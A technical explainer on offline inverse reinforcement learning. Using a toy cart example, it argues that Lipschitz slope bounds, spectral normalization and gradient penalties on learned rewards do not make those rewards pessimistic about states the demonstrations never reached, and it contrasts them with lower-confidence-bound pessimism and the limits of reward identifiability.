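# Why a Lipschitz-smooth learned reward is not pessimistic outside its training data

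## Rewards learned from fixed demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or its observed behavior, as defined in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021). The reward function gives every situation a number, and a machine can then learn to act so that it collects high numbers. The approach suits tasks where people find it easier to show good behavior than to write down what makes it good. Driving is a standard example, because nobody has a formula for driving well but recordings of good drivers are plentiful.

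Demonstrations cover only the situations the demonstrators encountered. The learned reward function still assigns a value to every other situation, and an agent that maximizes it may end up in one of them.

### States, rewards and values

The inverse problem uses the vocabulary of ordinary reinforcement learning, which goes from a known reward to good behavior. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a vehicle's speed. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as accelerating. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state; a random policy gives each action a probability. The dynamics of the environment determine which state follows a given state and action, perhaps with some chance involved. The reward is a number attached to each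 state, or to each pair of state and action.

An agent that took the largest immediate reward at every step would often do badly, since a good position now and then costs something to reach. Reinforcement learning therefore maximizes a long-run total in which later rewards count for less. The value of a state s is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow from it:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

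Here r₀ is the current reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. E is the average over randomness in the policy and the environment, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If the agent stays forever in a state with reward r, the sum is r/(1 − γ), or 100r when γ = 0.99. A small error in one state's reward can therefore cause a large error in value if the agent can stay there.

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions by someone who knows the task, usually called the expert. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) lists examples such as physicians' treatment decisions, customers' purchase histories, and helicopter flights by expert pilots. In each case, an analyst wants to find the reward that the expert was, in effect, maximizing.

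A large set of reward functions makes the same observed behavior optimal, a well-known problem that Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere is in this set because it makes all behavior optimal. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, point to another reward that is almost as trivial, which gives 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to everything else. Both functions are consistent with the demonstrations, but they assign different rewards to every action the expert did not take. A method therefore needs some further preference to choose one reward. Ng and Russell suggest heuristics that favor the reward that best separates the observed policy from worse ones.

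### What changes when the data are fixed

In the offline version of the problem, the learner receives one fixed set of demonstrations and nothing afterwards. The reasons for this restriction are mostly practical. Levine and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where nobody would test a half-trained policy on patients, but hospitals have long records of what physicians did.

In offline reinforcement learning, the log includes the reward that followed each action. Offline inverse reinforcement learning is harder in one respect, because the learner must infer the reward. In Kang's set-up, each entry contains only a state, an action and the next state. *SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) adds two common restrictions, that the learner does not know the environment's dynamics and that it cannot ask the expert further questions.

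In the online setting, by contrast, the learner can explore the environment and query the expert at will, as Lazzati and colleagues describe it. If the learner has accidentally given a high reward to an unusual state, a policy trained on that reward goes to the state, the learner finds that the expert does something else, and it can lower the reward. Offline, the error stays in the reward function because no new data arrive to correct it.

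Lazzati and colleagues define the support of a policy as the set of states, or state-action pairs, that it visits with positive probability. The support of the training data is likewise the set of states or pairs that the data cover. A state outside that set is off-support, and no training example fixes the reward there. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different definition, in which the support at each state is the set of actions whose share of the data exceeds a small threshold. This set is empty for a state that never occurs in the data.

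Collecting more demonstrations of the same kind does not remove the problem. Lazzati and colleagues note that a state-action pair outside the support of the policy that gathered the data never appears, even in the limit of infinitely many samples. More data reduce the error in the estimates inside the support, but even a million more recordings from the same careful driver would not reduce it outside.

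Off-support inputs are not necessarily bad. Ni and colleagues stress that an action missing from the data may be useful, and that the learner is uncertain about it but has no evidence that it is poor. The difficulty is that a fitted reward function does not indicate which of its values are backed by data.

### A thin fit, then a wide search

The failure has two stages. In the first, a training procedure fits the reward, typically a neural network, to the demonstrations. The fitting objective may include other terms, but the demonstrations constrain the network only at the states they contain. Elsewhere, its output is a by-product of the fit and of how that kind of network extrapolates. Azad and colleagues remark that expert demonstrations, by definition, cover only a narrow subset of the state space. For example, a good driver rarely skids, so the recordings contain hardly any skids.

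The second stage searches for a policy with a high value under the fitted reward. This search extends to every state the policy can reach, whether in the environment, a simulator or a learned dynamics model. The reward does not confine the search to the support of the demonstrations.

Levine and colleagues call the difficulty distributional shift: a function is trained on one distribution of states and then used on a different one. They give two causes. The first is that a new policy visits different states, which is a problem even for plain imitation. Suppose a policy learns to copy an expert's actions from correct labels and errs at a rate ε on states like those in the data. Over a run of H steps, the best general guarantee on the expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake can take the policy into unfamiliar states where it makes more. If the learner can instead gather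 new states under its own policy and get correct labels for them, the guarantee improves to Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bounds are 10 and 0.1 mistakes, ignoring a constant that appears in both.

The other cause is maximization. Unlike drift, which has no preferred direction, a search for high value moves toward the states the function rates highest, including those it rates highly by mistake. Underestimates do not offset this, because the policy simply avoids unseen states where the fitted reward is too low. Azad and colleagues make the same point about rewards in particular, noting that overestimates on unseen states and actions push the value estimates, and then the policy, away from the demonstrations.

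Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), whose paper *CLARE* proposes a more conservative way to learn rewards offline, call this problem "reward extrapolation error". They define it as the learned reward failing to explain the task correctly and misguiding the agent in unfamiliar situations. They trace the error to the partial coverage of the demonstrations and the flexibility of the networks that represent the reward. The lack of any true reward signal and the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described make it worse.

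The name follows "extrapolation error", which *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto et al., 2018) used for a fault in learned values. The value estimate for one state depends on the estimate for the next state and the action that the policy would choose in it. If the data contain nothing close to that next state-action pair, its estimate may be arbitrarily bad, and the error carries back to the estimate for the earlier state. The reward version occurs in the rewards from which values are computed. A method could compute values without error and still send the agent to the wrong place, because the rewards it adds up are wrong outside the support of the data.

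Park (2025) states in *BiCQL-ML* that existing methods often overestimate rewards for unseen actions. Azad and colleagues provide more concrete evidence from a simulated robot hand. They added random noise to expert recordings and summed the learned reward along the corrupted runs. When they had trained the reward on the demonstrations alone, the corrupted runs scored about as well as the clean ones, and the total fell only modestly even under heavy noise. Optimizing such a reward does little to keep a policy near the expert's behavior.

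Yue and colleagues took a standard inverse reinforcement learning method and used an existing offline algorithm inside it to train the policy, with no special protection for the reward. On four simulated walking and running tasks, with 10,000 steps of expert data, the resulting policies scored between roughly 0 and 48, while the expert data scored between about 3,600 and 10,700. Copying the expert's actions without a reward function gave scores between 242 and 1,798, and did better than the learned reward on every task. These results suggest that combining the two methods in the obvious way works poorly. They don't show that reward extrapolation was the only cause, since the method also relied on a learned model of the dynamics, and errors there could do similar damage.

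### The cart

In an invented example, a cart can travel at any speed from 0 to 10 m/s, and its state is its speed. The demonstrations cover 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 m/s, and the fitted rewards at those speeds are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Rewards like these could arise in several ways. For instance, Azad and colleagues give higher rewards to what the expert does often. Under a similar rule, a demonstrator who starts from rest and then spends most of the time near 4 m/s would produce rewards that rise with speed.

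Above 5 m/s the cart tips over. No demonstration shows this, because no demonstrator drove that fast.

The five fitted points lie on a straight line, and the simplest way to continue a straight line is to extend it. The learned reward then keeps rising at 0.5 per m/s and reaches 5 at 10 m/s. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of holding each speed for good is a hundred times its reward:

| Speed (m/s) | In the demonstrations? | What happens to the cart | Learned reward | Value of holding the speed |
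|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | stays upright | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | stays upright | 1 | 100 |
| 4 | yes | stays upright | 2 | 200 |
| 5 | no | stays upright | 2.5 | 250 |
| 10 | no | tips over | 5 | 500 |

Under this reward, driving at 10 m/s is worth 500, while driving at the best demonstrated speed, 4 m/s, is worth 200. Accounting for the time needed to accelerate changes these values little. If the cart starts at rest and gains 1 m/s per step, reaching and holding 10 m/s is worth about 473, and reaching and holding 4 m/s is worth about 195. A policy trained to maximize the learned reward will drive the cart as fast as it can, and the cart will tip over while accelerating.

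The straight line contradicts the demonstrations only if the cart can go faster than 4 m/s. In that case, a driver who gained 0.5 for every extra m/s would not have stopped at 4. The recordings don't show whether the cart can go faster, because they contain no attempt to do so, and a cart with a speed limiter set at 4 m/s could have produced the same log. Lazzati and colleagues prove a general version of this. The set of rewards compatible with the expert depends on the dynamics everywhere, including places the data never reach, so a learner cannot determine that set from offline data with partial coverage.

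The policy will leave the demonstrated speeds if just one unseen speed that the cart can hold has a learned reward above 2, even if that reward is less than 5. As a crude model, suppose the learned reward at each of the six unseen whole-number speeds from 5 to 10 independently had an even chance of being above or below 2. At least one would then be above 2 in 63 cases out of 64. Real networks give similar rewards to neighboring speeds, so the rewards are not independent and the true chance would be lower.

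The cart's straight-line reward rises steadily. A common safeguard, called a Lipschitz constraint, limits how steeply a learned reward can change between nearby states. This limit alone does not make the cart safe, because a reward with a capped slope can still keep rising outside the training data.

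## What a Lipschitz bound says and where it is enforced

A Lipschitz bound ties the difference between two rewards to the distance between their states. For a learned reward r, it requires that

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y)

for every pair of states x and y. Here d(x, y) is the distance between the two states, and L is a fixed number, in units of reward per unit of distance. The smallest L that satisfies the condition for all pairs is the Lipschitz constant of r. If the reward also depends on the action, x and y stand for state-action pairs.

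For the cart, the distance between two states is the difference in speed. The straight-line reward gains 0.5 for each extra m/s, so its Lipschitz constant is 0.5. A bound of L = 0.5 lets the rewards at 4 and 10 m/s differ by at most 0.5 × 6 = 3. The straight-line reward rises by exactly this maximum, from 2 to 5, and it satisfies the bound at every speed.

*L2C2* (2022), which applies slope bounds to reinforcement learning, states the definition for arbitrary metric spaces, so it works with any distance. But the common ways of enforcing the bound assume Euclidean distance between input vectors, which is a substantive choice.

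### From pairs of states to slopes

Training procedures usually work with the gradient ∇r(x), the vector of the reward's rates of change along each input coordinate, rather than comparing pairs of states directly. The gradient's length ‖∇r(x)‖ is the steepest slope at x. If a function is differentiable on a convex domain, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points, its Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient length anywhere in the domain. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) restates this standard result.

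If the slope of the reward never exceeds L, then along a straight line from x to y the reward changes by at most L times the distance between them. Conversely, if the slope exceeded L at some point, two states close together along the steepest direction there would violate the condition on pairs.

Convexity matters because the straight path between any two points has to stay inside the domain. Suppose a robot's state is its position in a building, and a thin wall separates two rooms. A function that is 0 in one room and 100 in the other has zero slope at every position the robot can occupy, but its values on either side of the wall differ by 100. A neural network accepts any vector as input, including a position inside the wall, so Luo and colleagues treat its domain as convex.

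### Continuity, height and smoothness

Continuity is a much weaker condition, since it only rules out jumps. A cart reward that falls linearly from 2 at 4 m/s to 0 at 4.001 m/s is continuous, even though it falls at a rate of 2,000 per m/s. An ordinary network with the usual activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions between layers) already has a finite Lipschitz constant, because it has finitely many layers and each layer has one. Describing a reward network as Lipschitz therefore conveys little without the value of L.

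A Lipschitz bound limits the reward's slope, and a cap on its height is a separate condition. Many networks end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Luo and colleagues prove that the sigmoid's own Lipschitz constant is 1/4, where some earlier work gave 1. The reward can still be steep if the network feeding the sigmoid is steep. For example, sigmoid(400x) stays between 0 and 1, but its slope at x = 0 is 100. A reward with a small slope can also become very large if the states extend far enough. With L = 0.5, the cart's rewards at 0 and 10 m/s can differ by as much as 5, but for a vehicle that reached 1,000 m/s, the rewards at 0 and 1,000 m/s could differ by as much as 500.

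The word "smooth" causes more confusion. *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (2020) calls it a "broad, vague, catch all term" when people apply it to neural networks. In work on learned rewards it often means that the reward has a slope bound. In optimization theory, a smooth function is one whose gradient is itself Lipschitz:

‖∇r(x) − ∇r(y)‖ ≤ β‖x − y‖

Smoothness in the optimizer's sense limits how quickly a function's slope can change. It neither implies nor follows from a Lipschitz bound, which limits the slope itself. The function |x| never has a slope steeper than 1, but it is not smooth because it has a kink at zero. The function x² is smooth with β = 2, but its slope grows without limit as x moves away from zero.

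### Bounds built into the weights

Most tools for enforcing a slope bound come from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator network produces synthetic data, such as images, and a discriminator network learns to tell it from real data. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) trains the discriminator to maximize its average output on real data minus its average output on generated data. Without a further constraint, this difference can grow without limit, because multiplying every output by ten also multiplies the difference by ten. With a slope bound of 1, the largest possible difference is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. The bound's original purpose was therefore to make this distance computable, not to lower the output on unfamiliar inputs.

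Adversarial imitation learning uses the setup of a generative adversarial network. The policy takes the place of the generator, the discriminator D learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the agent's, and a formula turns D's output into a reward.

*Wasserstein GAN* enforced the bound by weight clipping, which sets any weight outside a fixed range [−c, c] to the nearest endpoint after each update. Clipping limits how much each layer's weight matrix can stretch its input. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their constants, so the whole network has a slope bound too.

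That bound is very sensitive to c and to the network's architecture. For example, in a network with 12 layers of 100 by 100 weights and activation functions whose slope is at most 1, each layer can stretch a vector by at most 100c, so the bound for the whole network is (100c)¹². With c = 0.01 the bound is 1. With c = 0.1 it is 10¹², which is no restriction in practice, and with c = 0.001 it is 10⁻¹², which makes the network nearly constant.

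In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) tried the same three values of c on a real 12-layer network, and each time the training gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer. They also found that clipping pushed weights to the two ends of the allowed range and produced discriminators that were too simple for the data. *Wasserstein GAN* itself calls clipping a "clearly terrible way" to enforce the constraint, but uses it because it is simple and already worked well enough.

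*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduces spectral normalization, which divides each weight matrix W by its largest singular value, σ(W). This value is the most that W can stretch any vector, so after the division no layer can lengthen a vector. If the activation functions have slopes of at most 1, the network's Lipschitz constant is then at most 1, and multiplying the output by L changes the bound to L. Computing σ(W) exactly at every training step would be slow, so the method estimates it by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and rescales the result.

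The product of the layers' constants is only an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, and *Discriminator optimal transport* (2019) notes that it seems to overestimate the true constant in many cases. Suppose one layer doubles the horizontal coordinate and halves the vertical one, and the next layer does the reverse. Each can stretch a vector by a factor of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged. Spectral normalization divides each layer by 2, so together they shrink every vector to a quarter of its length, although the new bound of 1 would allow them to preserve it. A network with spectral normalization can thus be considerably flatter than its bound requires.

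Both methods restrict the weights, and the same weights process every input. Their bounds therefore hold at off-support states as well as at demonstrated ones (for spectral normalization, up to the error in estimating σ).

### The gradient penalty

Gulrajani and colleagues proposed the gradient penalty as a replacement for clipping. It leaves the weights free and adds a term to the training loss:

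λ · E[(‖∇D(x)‖ − k)²]

Here k is the target slope, λ is the weight of the penalty in the loss, and E is the average over sampled inputs x. The gradient in the penalty is with respect to the input, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. Each training step samples inputs, computes the slope of D at each one, and adjusts the weights to bring those slopes closer to k while still separating the two kinds of data. The usual settings are k = 1 and λ = 10. Gulrajani and colleagues used λ = 10 in all their experiments, from toy problems to large image networks.

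This form of the penalty is two-sided, meaning that it charges for slopes below k as well as above it. The one-sided form replaces the bracket with max(0, ‖∇D(x)‖ − k) and charges only for the excess. With the usual settings, the charges at a single sampled point are:

| Slope at the point | Two-sided penalty | One-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
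| 2 | 10 | 10 |

Under the two-sided form, a flat function receives the same penalty as one with twice the target slope. The gradient penalty flattens the learned function only where the slope would otherwise exceed 1. For the cart's reward at 7 m/s, where the slope is 0.5, the two-sided penalty would be 2.5, and training could remove it by making the reward twice as steep there.

The target of 1 comes from the Wasserstein setting. Gulrajani and colleagues prove that the best discriminator there has a slope of 1 almost everywhere on the real and generated data, and along straight lines between matched pairs of points, so a two-sided penalty adds little to the ideal discriminator's loss. They found the two-sided penalty slightly better than the one-sided form in early trials, but did not investigate this fully. Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017), in *On the regularization of Wasserstein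 GANs*, give theoretical arguments and experiments on several datasets in favor of the weaker, one-sided penalty.

In imitation learning, the main evidence comes from Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), *Lipschitzness is all you need to tame off-policy generative adversarial imitation learning*. The two forms performed similarly in their experiments, so they concluded that an upper limit on the slope is sufficient, though they kept the two-sided form. With k = 0, which does favor flatness, their agents learned poorly unless λ was very small.

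The one-sided form is closer to the definition of a Lipschitz bound, but neither form imposes a hard limit. The penalty is only one term in the loss, so the network can exceed the target slope at a sampled point if this reduces the other terms by more than it increases the penalty.

### Where the penalty acts

A more serious limitation is that the penalty acts only at the sampled inputs. Gulrajani and colleagues call enforcing the bound everywhere "intractable", so they compute the slope at random points on straight lines between real and generated data. Each point is εx + (1 − ε)x′, where x is a real sample, x′ is a generated sample and ε is a random number between 0 and 1. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) objects that a finite number of training steps leaves significant parts of the domain unexamined. Miyato and colleagues similarly argue that sample-based penalties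 cannot control the function outside the supports of the real and generated data without some heuristic addition.

Points on such lines also never lie beyond the samples at their ends. If the expert's speeds go up to 4 m/s and the agent has tried speeds up to 6 m/s, every sampled point lies between 0 and 6 m/s. The penalty is never applied at 10 m/s, so the slope there depends on how the network extrapolates. The penalty influences that extrapolation only through the weights that all inputs share.

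Blondé and colleagues compared three other sampling rules on simulated robots, with at most ten expert demonstrations per task. Their agents act in the simulator and store their experience in a buffer, so the discriminator keeps receiving agent samples. A purely offline learner would need a substitute for these, such as samples from a learned dynamics model.

One rule samples points on lines between expert and agent samples, as Gulrajani and colleagues do. Another adds random noise to expert samples, following the earlier method DRAGAN. Blondé and colleagues added a third, NAGARD, which adds the noise to agent samples instead. All three used k = 1 and λ = 10.

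The noise has a variance of 10 in each coordinate, or a standard deviation of about 3.2, which is large given that the simulator's observations lie between −5 and 5. In the humanoid task, a state and an action together contain 393 numbers, so the noise typically moves a sample by about √(10 × 393) ≈ 63. Most of the sampled points are therefore far from any expert or agent sample, and Blondé and colleagues describe the regions the two noise rules cover as virtually overlapping.

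To see how well each rule worked, they measured the slope of D at the actions the agent actually chose during evaluation. They scored each action with

exp(−max(0, ‖∇D‖ − k)²)

The score is 1 when the slope is within the bound, and it falls toward 0 as the slope rises above it. With k = 1, a slope of 1.5 scores 0.78, a slope of 2 scores 0.37, and a slope of 3 scores 0.02. An average score of 0.5 could mean that half of the actions satisfied the bound and the rest far exceeded it, or that every action had a slope of about 1.8.

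| Where the penalty applied | How the region changed in training | Score at the agent's own actions |
|---|---|---|
| Lines between expert and agent samples | Shrank as the agent approached the expert | Near 1 |
| Noise around expert samples | Stayed the same | 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the task |
| Noise around agent samples | Moved with the agent but kept its width | 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the task |
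| No penalty | – | Near 0 |

The last row shows that the discriminators did not satisfy the bound by accident. Blondé and colleagues also varied the penalty weight λ from 0.001 to 10, using samples on lines and a one-sided penalty. The score was mostly near 0 at λ = 0.001, rose with λ, and reached 1 at λ = 10.

Blondé and colleagues attribute the line rule's advantage to where it concentrates the penalty. As the agent improves, its samples move toward the expert's, so the lines between the two sets of samples cover a shrinking region that the agent is about to cross. The noise rules keep applying much of the penalty at points the policy will never visit again.

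The score was measured along the agent's own path, where the line rule puts most of its samples, so a score near 1 does not show what the slope is at states that neither the expert nor the agent has reached. Blondé and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee the bound everywhere in the space of states and actions, or even at the points where they apply the penalty.

*Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness* (Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues, 2021) uses a local penalty based on changes in the discriminator's output instead of its gradient. For each state in the discriminator's training data, the method searches within a fixed radius for the perturbation that changes D the most, then penalizes the size of the change in D. The search uses a limited number of steps and may miss the worst case. The penalty covers a small ball around each sample, where a gradient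 penalty examines a single point, but it too starts from states that the expert or the agent has visited.

### From the discriminator's slope to the reward's slope

The scores in the table concern D, whereas the agent maximizes a reward computed from D. Blondé and colleagues use

r = −log(1 − D)

where D lies between 0 and 1 and is high for pairs that look like the expert's. As D approaches 1, the reward grows without limit. Differentiating the formula gives

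∇r = ∇D / (1 − D)

so a slope bound of k on D guarantees only that the slope of the reward is at most k/(1 − D).

With k = 1, the limit on the reward's slope is 1/0.5 = 2 at D = 0.5 and 1/0.01 = 100 at D = 0.99. A discriminator that satisfies its bound can therefore produce a reward 100 times as steep as that bound. If D rises at its maximum slope of 1, it goes from 0.5 to 0.99 over a distance of 0.49, and the reward climbs from 0.69 to 4.61. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 takes a distance of only 0.009 and adds another 2.3. Since D can be arbitrarily close to 1, no single number limits the reward's slope for every discriminator that meets the bound.

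Blondé and colleagues recognize this and argue that it matters little in practice. An untrained agent's scores are near 0, where the limit on the reward's slope is close to k. As the agent learns to imitate the expert, its scores move toward 0.5, where the discriminator cannot tell the two apart. On this account, D stays well below 1 throughout training, and the reward's slope stays within a moderate bound. The slope of the alternative reward, log D, can instead reach k/D, which is largest at the start of training, when D is near 0. They suggest that this explains its poor results in their tests.

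The argument is reasonable for the agent's own samples, but not for the whole space. The discriminator's target for expert samples is 1, so D may come close to 1 around the demonstrations before the agent matches the expert. At an off-support state, there are no expert or agent samples to keep D near 0.5. If the network outputs 0.99 there, the reward is high and may also be very steep, even though D itself satisfies the bound.

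Bounding f, the network's output before the final sigmoid, avoids this problem. Since D = sigmoid(f), the reward −log(1 − D) equals log(1 + eᶠ), and its slope is D times the slope of f. Because D is less than 1, a Lipschitz bound of k on f is also a bound of k on the reward, however close D is to 1. Spectral normalization, as Miyato and colleagues define it, already applies to f. A designer could also compute the gradient penalty on f, but it would still act only at the sampled points.

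## What pessimism about unseen states means

Pessimism requires a reward estimate to be low wherever few data support it, whereas a slope bound only limits how much the reward can differ between two states. Pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, where the logged data include measured rewards, so the definition needs some changes to apply to rewards inferred from demonstrations.

### Lower confidence bounds

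In offline reinforcement learning, a pessimistic estimate is the ordinary estimate minus a penalty that grows with uncertainty. If the penalty is large enough, the result is a lower confidence bound, which means the true value is very probably at least that high. The learner then chooses the option with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate.

Suppose a log covers two options, and the penalty after n trials is 1/√n:

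| Option | Trials | Average reward | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| B | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |

B has the higher average, but that average comes from a single reading that may have been lucky. A has the higher lower bound, so the learner chooses A. B may still be good. If 19 trials of B had averaged 1.0, its lower bound would have been slightly above A's, and the learner would have chosen B. An option that nobody has tried gets an infinite penalty.

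Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that choosing the option with the highest average observed reward can fail however large the log is. In their example, the good option has a true mean reward of 1 and the bad option has one of 0, and each reading includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The log has only one trial of the bad option, and the rest are of the good option. The learner picks the bad option with a probability of at least 7.5%, because more trials of the good option don't correct the single reading of the bad one.

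Their own penalty is √(2 log(4A/δ)/n), where A is the number of options and δ is the accepted probability of failure. For two options and δ = 0.05, it is about 3.2/√n. The simple penalty of 1/√n is therefore too small to give 95% confidence at that noise level, although it ranks the two options in the table the same way.

The same method works for problems with many states and steps. Online methods encourage exploration by adding a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions. An offline learner cannot explore, so *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) subtracts this term instead.

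For a state-action pair with no data, Chen and colleagues use a penalty slightly above 1/(1 − γ). Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ). They replace negative results with 0, so every unseen pair gets the lowest possible value. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is about 100 times the largest possible one-step reward.

### What the penalty buys

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a short argument for why this works. Let R(a) be the true mean reward of option a, let R⁻(a) be a valid lower bound on it, and let â be the option with the highest lower bound. For any other option c,

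R(â) ≥ R⁻(â) ≥ R⁻(c)

so the learner loses at most R(c) − R⁻(c) by choosing â over c. That loss depends only on how far the lower bound underestimates c. Poor estimates of all the other options do no harm, provided their lower bounds are valid.

The argument applies to policies too. A learner that maximizes a lower bound on value can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data do not cover the best policy. If it maximizes its plain estimates instead, they must be accurate for every policy it might choose, which can be impossible. Jiang and Xie describe a decision tree in which each sequence of actions leads to its own endpoint. With 2 actions and 20 steps there are 2²⁰ paths, or about a million, so no dataset can give each path more than a tiny share of its samples.

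Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure coverage with a coefficient C*. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the best policy visits the pair to how often the pair occurs in the data. If there is only one state and the best action makes up a tenth of the data, C* is 10. The guarantee for the lower-bound method with N samples then has the form √(C*/N), up to logarithmic factors.

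Purely expert data are the extreme case, C* = 1, where pessimism is not always the best method. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, with a single state and C* below 2, choosing the most frequent action makes the expected loss shrink exponentially with N, faster than the guarantee for the lower-bound method. An action's frequency in expert data is evidence that the action is good. A learner that infers a reward from demonstrations and then searches widely for a policy that scores well under it can lose this advantage, because that policy no longer has to do what the expert usually did.

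### Inferred rewards have no natural zero or scale

These guarantees need lower bounds that lie below the true quantity. A learner that can measure rewards can get such bounds from repeated measurements. For sequential problems, Chen and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the learner knows the reward function exactly and is uncertain only about what each action leads to. Demonstrations provide neither reward measurements nor a known reward function, so a thousand more recordings of the cart at 4 m/s would not show whether the reward there is 2 or −8.

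Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that the degeneracy Ng and Russell described often remains even in the limit of infinite data. The simplest reward changes that do not affect behavior are multiplying every reward by a positive number and, in a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward.

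Suppose we subtract 10 from all the cart's rewards. The demonstrated speeds now score between −10 and −8, and 10 m/s scores −5 instead of 5. Every policy loses 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000 in value, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the true reward for tipping over is −1, the shifted reward at 10 m/s is below the true reward, but the policy still drives the cart to that speed.

Potential-based shaping allows many more changes. It picks an arbitrary number Φ(s) for each state, called the potential, and adds

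γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for a step from s to s′. Over a whole run, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, and only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. All policies that start in s₀ therefore gain or lose the same amount.

For the cart, let Φ be 1,000 at 10 m/s and 0 at every other speed. Each step spent holding 10 m/s now earns 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −5, less than at any demonstrated speed. But the step from 9 to 10 m/s earns an extra 990, which exactly offsets the later losses. From rest, reaching and holding 10 m/s is still worth about 473, against about 195 for 4 m/s. A low reward for staying in an unseen state therefore gives no protection if the reward for entering it is high.

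Theoretical work often assumes an expert who chooses better actions more often, but not always. The probability of an action is then proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the value of taking it (including a bonus for random choice later on) and β sets how random the expert is. Under this assumption, the reward

r(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

reproduces the expert's probabilities π(a|s) for any function v, and v is then the value function. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the consequence that observing a single expert leaves one free number per state. The scale is free as well unless the analyst knows β, since multiplying both the reward and β by ten leaves the probabilities unchanged.

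*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends these results to continuous states and actions. In that setting, the expert's behavior determines the reward only up to shaping and arbitrary changes on sets the expert never visits. The paper's ideal expert gives every action some probability, so those sets contain only what the expert could not reach. A finite log of a careful driver leaves out far more, including states the driver could have reached but didn't.

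More varied data can remove some of the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that if experts act with a known degree of randomness, an analyst can recover the reward they share up to a constant by observing them pursue it under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. A fixed set of recordings from one cart lacks this variation.

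The ambiguity is worst for comparisons between states, which are the comparisons that matter outside the training data. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) extracts a score for actions from demonstrations and proves that, in the ideal case, it ranks the actions within each state correctly. The difference between scores in two states also contains an unknown term, c(s) − c(s′), because demonstrations show which actions the expert prefers in a state but not how good it is to be in that state.

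### Scoring below the demonstrated states

"Below the true reward" therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the reward's zero, scale and form. A relative definition, which requires fewer assumptions, is that a learned reward is pessimistic about an unseen state if it scores that state below the nearby demonstrated states.

Scaling by a positive number and adding a constant both preserve the order of rewards, so neither affects this test. Shaping can change the order, as the potential at 10 m/s did. By convention, the reward usually depends only on the current state, which rules out a special bonus for the step from 9 to 10 m/s.

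Relative pessimism also guarantees less than a lower confidence bound. An unseen state may score below its neighbors but still above its true value, whatever scale is used. The aim is to keep the policy close to the demonstrator's behavior, so the result can be only as good as the demonstrations. Relative pessimism may also exclude a good state that the demonstrator missed.

The test depends on the baseline. For the cart at 10 m/s, three possible baselines give these limits on the reward for holding that speed:

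| Baseline | Original rewards | After adding 3 to every reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest demonstrated state (4 m/s) | below 2 | below 5 |
| Worst demonstrated state (0 m/s) | below 0 | below 3 |
| Ending the episode | below 0 | below 0 |

If every unseen state scores below its nearest demonstrated state, none can score above the best demonstrated one. A policy that can hold the best demonstrated state then can't get a higher reward by settling anywhere else. But a reward of 1.9 at 10 m/s meets this condition and is still higher than the 1.5 at 3 m/s. If a new gearbox could hold 3 or 10 m/s but not 4, the policy would choose 10. Whether a reward meets the condition also depends on the metric used to find the nearest demonstrated state.

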